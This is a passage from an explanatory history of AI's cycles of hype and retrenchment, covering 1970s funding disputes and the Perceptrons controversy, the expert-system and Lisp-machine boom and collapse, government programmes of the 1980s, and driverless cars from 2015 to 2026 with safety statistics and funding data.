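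The law alone therefore cannot explain why the large AI laboratories struggled in the mid-1970s. ARPA had also become stricter about projects than it was in the 1960s. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, expected researchers to explain what each project was trying to do, who would care if it succeeded, what it would cost and which tests would measure its progress. Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, for example, adapted by applying their AI work to subjects relevant to the Navy. ARPA had paid for their mobile robot, Shakey, until 1972. By 1977 it was paying them to build a program that answered English questions about a database of naval ships.

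### The dispute over "Perceptrons"

Neural networks had lost much of their support before Lighthill began his survey. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with Navy funding. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. A training rule adjusts the weights after each mistake. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines of this kind cannot compute some very simple functions.

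The best-known example is "exclusive or", for which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The machine has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first input on, w₁ > t.
- With only the second input on, w₂ > t.
- With both inputs on, the output must be off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so longer training would not help.

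Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that first pass the inputs through a layer of fixed detectors. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of inputs is on only if at least one detector looks at all the inputs. A middle layer of adjustable units lets a perceptron compute "exclusive or", but nobody then had a good general method of training such a layer. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons in this way would be sterile, which turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a procedure called back-propagation could train middle layers effectively.

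Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, follows three research groups, two of which had changed direction before Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved towards signal processing, and the SRI group towards symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules, which was used in the robot Shakey. Rosenblatt continued until he died in a boating accident in 1971. These dates don't fit well with the usual story that the book ended neural network research. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official version, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that the approach had to be abandoned, became established because it made symbolic AI look legitimate.

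Papert (1988) mocked the story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, with himself in a leading role. But he admitted that some hostility lay behind *Perceptrons*, partly because he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. Most likely, researchers were already leaving the field because they lacked a training method, and the book then gave sponsors a respectable reason not to fund their return.

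### Haigh's case against a first winter

Britain's caution, ARPA's new demands and the retreat from neural networks are the main evidence for a winter in the 1970s. Haigh objects in Communications of the ACM that all of this describes only a few famous laboratories. He looked for signs of a shrinking field and found none. SIGART's membership roughly doubled in the four years before 1973, growing by about 19 per cent a year, and then grew by about 23 per cent a year during the supposed winter. Its parent association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's growth was not just due to more people working with computers. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In Google's database of digitised books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, after stalling for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period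 most histories call a golden age.

This is strong evidence against a collapse of interest. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because Haigh has no funding totals and more researchers could have been sharing less money. He also has no count of research papers, and only suspects that publications would show the same growth. A membership list dominated by Americans is also a poor guide to Britain, where the case for a decline is strongest. Haigh does not deny that some laboratories suffered, and a summary of his interview with the podcast network TWiT refers to a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

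The 1970s do not qualify as a winter because interest in AI rose, even if total spending turns out to have dropped. Lighthill, a distinguished scientist, dismissed intelligent robots on television, and his judgement was fair if measured against what AI's founders had promised. Meanwhile, many researchers were giving up the search for one general method and filling their programs with specialist knowledge, as Dendral's developers had done. Lighthill had recommended much the same thing. He expected it to split the field, but within a few years companies were buying the resulting programs as artificial intelligence.

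## Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1980 to 1993

Around 1980, companies began to buy programs called expert systems. Each combined a set of if-then rules, which expressed what a specialist knew about one subject, with an *inference engine*, a general program that worked out which rules applied to a given case. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group had built Dendral, offered these systems as a substitute for scarce and expensive specialists.

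### A short chain of rules

Suppose a manufacturer wants to check computer orders for missing parts. Three invented rules would do some of the work:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order includes a disk controller and the main cabinet has no free slot, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet, add a cable to join the two cabinets.

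A customer orders a disk drive and enough other equipment to fill the main cabinet. At first only rule 1 applies. Once the engine has added the controller, rule 2 applies, and adding the second cabinet then makes rule 3 apply. The customer gets three parts that she forgot to order, and the program can print the chain of rules that led to each one.

This is *forward chaining*, which runs from facts to consequences. Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, worked mainly by *backward chaining*. It started from a possible conclusion, such as a particular bacterium, looked for rules that would establish it, and asked the doctor for the facts needed to apply those rules.

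Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, they traced it back to the faulty rule and returned to the specialist. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept the engine, which could then take rules on other subjects. Start-ups sold empty systems of this kind as "shells". According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional.

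### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best evidence for the sales pitch came from Digital Equipment Corporation, a large minicomputer maker. Customers chose the parts of a Digital VAX computer separately, so an order might lack a cable or include more boards than the cabinet could hold. Specialists checked the orders, and Digital assembled and tested each machine in a plant before shipping it. John McDermott's program R1, which Digital renamed XCON, took an order, added whatever was missing and produced diagrams showing technicians where each part belonged. Digital could then drop much of the checking and testing, which shortened delivery times by months.

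Digital claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Some popular histories spread the same $40 million over six years, which would make the saving much smaller. Either way, the estimate was the company's own. XCON certainly did useful work, but it needed far more than a few hundred rules:

| Year | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 480 |
| 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1987 | about 6,200 |
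| 1989 | more than 10,000 |

The number of rules grew because Digital kept releasing new products. Old rules needed attention too, and Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that about half of the rules changed every year. A new rule can also interfere with an existing one, for example by adding a part that takes the last free slot. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so when the number of rules grew 21-fold, from 480 to 10,000, the number of pairs grew 435-fold, from about 115,000 to about 50 million. In most pairs the rules don't affect each other, but the maintainers had to know which ones did.

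By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total was about $6 million a year, well below the saving that Digital claimed. The systems were worth the expense because Digital handled a huge number of similar orders, in which mistakes were costly. Few other companies had such a task. Customers who had bought a program to replace experts had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of these specialists had pushed up their wages.

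### Outside the rules

The three rules above also show how an expert system can fail. If a customer who owns a spare disk controller orders only a drive, rule 1 adds a controller he does not need. If Digital's engineers then design a drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 adds a useless part to every order for it. A clerk would notice the problem by the second or third complaint. The program repeats the mistake until somebody rewrites the rule, because it cannot learn and has no information about anything beyond the order.

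Researchers called this weakness *brittleness*. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes it as unreliable results at or beyond the boundary of a system's knowledge, and lists it with the lack of common sense, difficulty handling uncertain information and the cost of maintenance. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to describe answering a medical program's questions with facts about his rusty car. The program, which had no rule that the patient must be a person, diagnosed measles.

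Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a store of everyday knowledge that other programs could use. He estimated that writing it would take about 2,000 person-years, after which it could learn the rest by reading. This was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical in 1960. Cyc still exists and has grown to 30 million rules, but it never became able to learn the rest by reading. One reason, according to Haigh, is that a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

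Even a reliable system could disappoint its buyers. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed perfectly would save the doctor little time. In an airline, several clerks may handle one booking over a number of days, and they most need a shared database, with any AI built into it. Shells also came without any knowledge, and collecting that knowledge accounted for most of the cost of an expert system.

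Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold, disputed ideas, had impressive prototypes, and were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. Oracle and other database companies prospered, so it is hard to blame the failure of expert systems on university research or enthusiasm itself. Haigh argues that expert systems failed because most customers could not develop the skills to use them well.

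### A computer for one language

The boom also created a market for hardware. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language for handling lists of symbols, and Lisp programs ran slowly on ordinary computers. In Lisp a value may be a number, a word or a list, and the computer has to check which it is before, say, adding two values. Lisp programs also constantly create and discard lists, so the computer has to keep reclaiming memory.

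In the mid-1970s Richard Greenblatt and colleagues at MIT began building computers specifically for Lisp. The commercial versions attached a few extra bits, known as a *tag*, to each value to mark its type. The circuits could check the tags while performing an operation such as addition, so the check took almost no time. Each machine served a single user and came with programming tools that many of their users still admire. Members of the MIT laboratory founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., and Texas Instruments and Xerox brought out their own machines.

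Lisp machine makers had too few customers to spread design costs widely. As an invented example, if a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 2,000 machines must recover $10,000 on each, while one that sells 100,000 must recover only $200 and can afford to design its next processor sooner. Sun and Apollo had this advantage of scale. They sold general-purpose workstations to engineers, banks and universities, and their machines improved faster than the specialised ones. By about 1987, software companies such as Lucid and Franz were selling versions of Lisp that ran well on these workstations.

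Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, but Symbolics took longer to fail, although some histories say that the industry, worth half a billion dollars, vanished in a single year. Symbolics had sold shares to the public in 1984 and registered the first .com address in 1985. As sales fell, it laid off staff, and in 1988 its board removed Russell Noftsker, a founder. It later adapted its software to run on Digital's processors, effectively admitting that its own hardware no longer mattered. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese analysis of 914 AI companies, dates Symbolics's filing for bankruptcy protection to 1993. Two years later a finance company bought its assets for about $535,000, and the shareholders got nothing.

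A customer who replaced a Symbolics machine with a Sun workstation could run the same AI programs for less money, so the collapse of the Lisp machine market is not evidence that AI programs had stopped improving. But an investor who knew AI through the companies that sold it could not tell the collapse of that market from a halt in AI progress.

### Tokyo and Washington

Governments had joined the boom largely because of Japan. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme under Kazuhiro Fuchi at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo. The planners wanted computers that would reason from stored knowledge, hold a conversation and translate between languages. They based the design on logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and the computer runs it by drawing inferences from them. Special hardware would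 divide the inferences among many processors.

Feigenbaum presented the project to Americans as a serious economic threat. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, he asked for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain's Alvey Programme, the European programme ESPRIT and the American industrial consortium that paid for Cyc all date from the same period.

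ICOT built much of the hardware it had planned, including parallel machines with hundreds of processors and an operating system written in a logic language, but it never produced the computer that could converse and translate. Ordinary processors had become much faster, so ICOT's specialized machines faced the same competition as Lisp machines. Few programmers outside the project used its languages. The ten-year project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million, and a New York Times headline called it Japan's "Lost Generation". The ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it.

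The Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's answer to Japan, ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA imagined a machine that would carry out ten billion instructions a second to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Congress funded more concrete projects: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy plan battles.

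The plan assumed that the existing methods for expert systems, language and vision needed only faster computers. Much of the money therefore went into chips and parallel machines. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. It expected the projects to fit together at the end, but they mostly did not. The land vehicle could follow a road near Denver that its engineers knew well, at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, by the time DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987.

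That year Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the DARPA office that ran the programme. McCorduck wrote that he cut AI "deeply and brutally". Schwartz thought an agency with limited money should behave like a surfer waiting for a good wave, not a swimmer dog-paddling in every direction, and he did not believe AI was the next wave. The Reagan administration's budget cuts added to the pressure to cut AI. Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing, which meant numerical work.

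The figure of $1 billion is therefore a poor measure of what AI received, since it includes the hardware and covers several years in which AI was out of favour. The programme did have some success, in speech research and in planning. In 1991 the American military used DART, a planning program that DARPA had funded, to organise transport for the Gulf War. DARPA officials later claimed that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. That claim depends on a guess about what the same planning would have cost without DART but, unlike the land vehicle, which never reached real use, DART was in use within months.

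### How large was the collapse?

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held the field's main American conference, which by the mid-1980s was also a trade fair. Huxiu gives its attendance as 5,334 in 1986 and 1,379 in 1993. The association's documents support a steep fall, though not those exact numbers. Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, reported 5,588 paid attendees for 1988, plus 1,731 exhibitors' staff. If the counts are comparable, the conference was slightly larger in 1988 than in 1986, the supposed peak. Haigh's figures in *Communications of the ACM* peak in 1986, but they combine several conferences, so they confirm the decline but neither AAAI number. The 1993 figure is plausible but unverified.

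The association's records are better evidence. AAAI (1993) recorded in its council minutes that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" as industry turned to other areas, and that membership had fallen for two years. The accounts for 1987 and 1992 show that profit on exhibits and on tutorials, the paid courses that newcomers took, fell as a result. Excluding interest, dividends and gains on securities, the association made almost $1 million in 1987 and lost about $290,000 in 1992.

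Researchers submitted more papers to the AAAI conference in 1990, three years after the Lisp machine market collapsed, than in 1986, and submissions fell only afterwards. ConfIDent's *AAAI 1986* (2023), an entry in an online database of conferences, lists 817 submissions. The entries *AAAI 1990*, *AAAI 1992* and *AAAI 1993* list 892, 636 and 524. Part of the drop in 1993 may reflect competition, because the main international AI conference also met that year, as it did not in 1990 or 1992. But submissions had already fallen 29 per cent between 1990 and 1992.

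| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI conference attendance (Huxiu) | 5,334 in 1986 | 1,379 in 1993 | −74% |
| Profit on AAAI exhibits | $380,086 in 1987 | $11,093 in 1992 | −97% |
| Profit on AAAI tutorials | $594,434 in 1987 | $87,283 in 1992 | −85% |
| Papers submitted to the AAAI conference | 892 in 1990 | 524 in 1993 | −41% |
| Papers at AAAI's conference on AI in actual use (Senator) | 30 in 1989 | 16 in 1993 | −47% |

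The commercial measures fell first and furthest, which fits who had been attending the conference. In 1988 only 22 per cent of attendees described themselves as research scientists, deans, professors or teachers. Most of the others were engineers, managers and programmers in industry or government, and they had little reason to return once their employers lost interest.

Company failures are harder to count. The four best-known expert-systems firms all outlived 1993, although sales slumped and Haigh writes of the collapse of a short-lived industry. They survived as modest software and consulting businesses, which was less than their investors had expected. The British company Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference Corporation was sold a year later. Teknowledge continued until some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

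There is no good total for research funding either. Haigh reports that grants became harder to get and that this hurt graduate students and young researchers most, but he found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. In 1991, after the industry had collapsed, the two main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover. Huxiu's judgement that money and people left AI together at the end of the 1980s is true of business but not of universities.

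### What ended and what continued

The market for Lisp machines disappeared in these years because general-purpose computers did the same work for less. Writing down an expert's knowledge by hand failed wherever the subject was broad or changed quickly. The largest promises, such as Feigenbaum's few hundred rules and DARPA's thinking machine, proved wrong by a wide margin.

If-then rules themselves survived. Oracle and other companies built them into their databases, and in the 1990s programmers called much the same technique "business logic". Rules also became central to network security. NASA's CLIPS, a free rule engine, ran on ordinary personal computers. Outsiders didn't see any of this as progress in AI, partly because the suppliers no longer called it AI.

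The weaknesses of expert systems also gave researchers problems to work on, and handling uncertainty was one of the most productive. Mycin attached a number between 0 and 1 to each supported conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, the program combined them as x + y(1 − x). Suppose that two newspapers report that a factory has closed, and a rule gives each report a strength of 0.6. Their combined strength is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. If both papers copied the same agency story, the second report adds no evidence and the strength should stay at 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.84.

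Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). His Bayesian networks are diagrams in which arrows show which facts depend on which, with a probability table for each fact. The agency story would appear as the common source of both newspaper reports, so the calculation would not count it twice. Within a few years probability was a standard part of AI. It also underlay statistical speech recognition, which was improving during the same period. The book appeared a year after Schwartz arrived at DARPA, when AI's reputation with its sponsors was already falling.

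Neural network researchers, who had little to do with the expert-systems boom, had their own meeting from 1987, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a small network to steer Navlab, a van developed partly with funding from the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that displaced expert systems helped neural network researchers by giving them the power to train larger networks. Still, neural networks stayed on the margins of the field until the 2010s, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, between 1995 and 2010.

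## Driverless cars, 2015 to 2026

A driverless car steers, brakes and finds its way through traffic with nobody ready to take over. By 2015 engineers had been demonstrating such vehicles for decades. DARPA returned to the problem by holding races for them between 2004 and 2007, and in 2009 Google hired several of the leading engineers for a project of its own. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

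### Promises with dates

Ten months later Ford promised a car of the same kind by 2021. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that it would have no steering wheel or pedals and would be used first for commercial ride-hailing or ride-sharing. Ford's announcement, reprinted in The Machinist, specified a "high-volume" vehicle at level 4, which means it would drive without supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. To meet the date, Ford invested in technology start-ups, including $75 million in Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors, according to Korosec (2016), in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*.

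Other companies set dates too. In 2017 General Motors (GM) said it would have driverless taxis in several cities in 2019. In 2018 Waymo, formerly Google's project, announced an order of up to 20,000 Jaguars over two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time. Huxiu counted 95 dated promises about driverless cars. Companies had kept six of them by late 2026, although some of the target dates may not have passed yet. Huxiu also argues that optimistic timetables help raise money, and that much of the research would have had no funding without them.

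Ford put most of its effort into Argo AI, a start-up it began funding in 2017 and later shared with Volkswagen. The two carmakers closed Argo in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved to simpler systems that assist a human driver. GM's subsidiary Cruise got further and began charging passengers in San Francisco in June 2022, but lost its California permits after an accident in October 2023. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after Cruise had lost more than $10 billion.

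### How many miles would be enough?

A demonstration is weak evidence of safety because crashes are rare even for bad drivers. American drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. A driverless car that crashes ten times as often would complete a 20-mile demonstration without a crash 99.96 per cent of the time, and one that crashes a hundred times as often would still do so 99.6 per cent of the time.

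The crash rate comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2016. They asked how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves on deaths. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the probability of getting through one mile without a death was R = 1 − 0.0000000109. The probability of getting through n miles without a death is Rⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that a system is no worse than people, n has to be so large that a system exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

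Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that driverless cars were safe before their public release. They calculated that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If one person died, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it would be about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015.

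*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it with an exact formula. They used the normal approximation only where they expected more than 30 deaths. There is a better objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, where one contributor points out that nobody builds a driverless car without many precautions, so the miles should be added to earlier evidence rather than considered alone.

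An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than a human driver or three times more dangerous, and engineering tests make it 80 per cent likely that the car is safer. After 100 million miles without a death, that probability rises to 99 per cent. If the tests had supported a starting estimate of only 20 per cent, the same miles would raise it to about 86 per cent. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, and most of the evidence for that estimate comes from the developer.

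Waymo has since driven about as far as RAND's minimum, mostly by running a taxi service. It reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By then its cars had been in two fatal crashes, and Observer's *Waymo Valued at $126B as Co-CEOs Accelerate Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars were not responsible for either. RAND's rate counts deaths regardless of fault, and at that rate human driving would result in 2.2 deaths over the same distance. Two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo is safer or less safe than human drivers, because they are compatible with a death rate nearly three times the human one and with a much lower one.

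### Rare situations, restricted areas and remote help

Driverless cars are hard to develop beyond a good demonstration because odd events are individually rare but collectively common. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles, it will meet an odd event every 10,000 miles on average. After a million miles of testing, the developers will have seen about 100 kinds, so 99 per cent of the odd events still to come will be of kinds they haven't seen.

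The Cruise accident was one such event. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still struck her before stopping. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was supposed to after a minor crash, and dragged her about six metres. California's regulators also accused Cruise of withholding the video of the dragging, so the suspension was partly about the company's honesty.

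Waymo has also had trouble with unusual conditions. Federal investigators opened inquiries after one of its cars struck a child and others illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It also stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026.

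Developers reduce surprises by limiting where and when the cars drive. Engineers call these limits the *operational design domain*. Waymo's cars keep to roads the company has already mapped, and for years it offered passengers no freeway trips. Harpy's narrow grammar had made speech recognition manageable in much the same way. Unlike Harpy, a restricted taxi service is useful to anyone whose trip falls inside its area, and the company can enlarge that area step by step.

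When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can request help from staff at a remote centre. Waymo's staff normally answer questions or suggest a path, and the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Hubbard (2026) analysed the company's filings to the California regulator for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The filings list 161,824 stops for remote assistance, about four for every hundred rides or one for every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise's staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, though the two companies may not count the same events. The software is therefore less independent than an empty driver's seat suggests, but at Waymo's rate the cars drive nearly all of the distance without help.

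### The service in 2026

Waymo's commercial service started in Phoenix in 2020. On 1 September 2026 it opened to the public in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing the total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026, still far below the million a day it had announced in 2018.

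California publishes more detail. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Growth within the year was weaker. Third-quarter rides were 3 per cent below the second-quarter total, which Hubbard links to the freeway pause, and September's weekly average was only about 8 per cent above the weekly peak in April. Meanwhile the cars drove 18 per cent more miles, and 47.9 per cent of all miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare new areas.

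Waymo's American rivals were much smaller when Observer compared them in February. Tesla had launched about 60 robotaxis in Austin, with human supervisors. Amazon's Zoox had about 50 vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, the design Ford had promised for 2021. The competitor closest in size is Baidu's Apollo Go in China. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 240,000 a week. Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion* (2026) describes Apollo Go as growing rapidly.

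### Does Waymo crash less than people do?

Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough for a first comparison with human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published one in 2024. Others worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Insurance data avoid the problem that companies and private drivers report crashes differently, but they mostly leave out crashes for which somebody else was liable.

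The first large independent study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared the crash reports that federal rules require from driverless-car companies with state databases of police-reported crashes. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the companies had to report even trivial contacts. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers began with 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles.

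| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | Crashes or claims | Injury crashes or claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | 55% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | 88% fewer (property damage) | 92% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | 68% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | no figure | 82% fewer |

Waymo also claims 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, a figure based on very few events. On its data to March 2026, Waymo put the reduction at 94 per cent, or 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. Even so, chance alone could hardly explain a difference that large.

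Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical of the IIHS result because the data on driverless cars needed so much sorting. The choice of which crashes to keep does matter, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. At that rate, people would have about 203 crashes over 50 million miles, so the researchers would have had to leave out some 140 driverless Waymo crashes by mistake to erase the difference. The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4 per cent more. Teoh and colleagues had submitted the work to a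 journal when the institute released it in July.

A crash is less likely to hurt anyone when the driverless car is empty, however well or badly the software drives. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. In Jang's comparison, 44 per cent of crashes with an occupied driverless car caused an injury, against 14 per cent with an empty one and 66 per cent with a human driver. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars. A rough correction with Jang's figures would reduce the IIHS result from 81 per cent fewer injury crashes to about 70 per cent. This is still a large reduction, though trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and speed.

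Jang also compared the types of crash, which requires no mileage data and so can include companies other than Waymo. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking car for every car struck. Driverless cars were the striking car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. This ratio would make them look safer than they are if they brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, but Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact. Driverless cars also had proportionally fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer crashes while turning across oncoming traffic, although the software that sorted the crashes into types was right about three-quarters of the time.

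Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that human drivers set too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The insurance study partly tested this by also comparing Waymo with newer cars that have driver-assistance systems. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid, but a poor one for a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo.

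Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal that Waymo's cars have lower crash rates than humans "in the areas they operate". The evidence supports that claim, but it does not cover snowy roads that Waymo has never served. It also does not cover Waymo's rivals, because only Waymo gave the IIHS its mileage. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate.

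### The money leaves and comes back

Investors had mostly withdrawn before this evidence existed. Funding for driverless-car companies fell 85 per cent, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, according to Huxiu's database (in 2025 dollars). These totals count funding rounds, so they exclude what parent companies spend directly. GM alone lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023. But Ford had already left the field by then and GM soon followed, so parent companies' spending was shrinking too.

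Other sources confirm the recovery but disagree about its size. Vidal and Gupta (2026) of S&P Global include suppliers and a maker of unmanned boats. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (*השקעות שוברות שיאים*) reports a count by the data company Crunchbase that includes a defence firm. Huxiu follows a selected list of companies, so its total for eleven months is smaller than the others' totals for four months. The size of the peak is also uncertain. Live in the Future, a less reliable site that also uses Crunchbase data, puts investment in 2021 below $9 billion.

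| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huxiu | no figure | $18.7 billion, January to November |
| Vidal and Gupta | $10.2 billion | $23.3 billion, to 28 April |
| Crunchbase, in Kikar HaShabbat | $5.9 billion | $21.4 billion, to April |

Waymo's $16 billion funding round in February dominates all three counts for 2026. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that $13 billion of it would come from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Without Alphabet's share, Huxiu's total for 2026 would be about $6 billion, roughly half that of 2021. On Crunchbase's figures, funding outside the largest deals has stayed between $2 billion and $2.8 billion a year since 2022. In Huxiu's database, the leading recipient's share of funding rose from 23 per cent between 2016 and 2021, when it was Cruise, to 68 per cent between 2024 and 2026, when it was Waymo. Most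 of the renewed investment went to a company that had a working service, and most other companies received little.

AI as a whole had no comparable fall. According to Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey cited by Huxiu, private investment in AI worldwide fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. While driverless-car companies were running short of money, funding for developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, rose from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023. This was not an AI winter, because one branch of AI lost most of its funding while another boomed.

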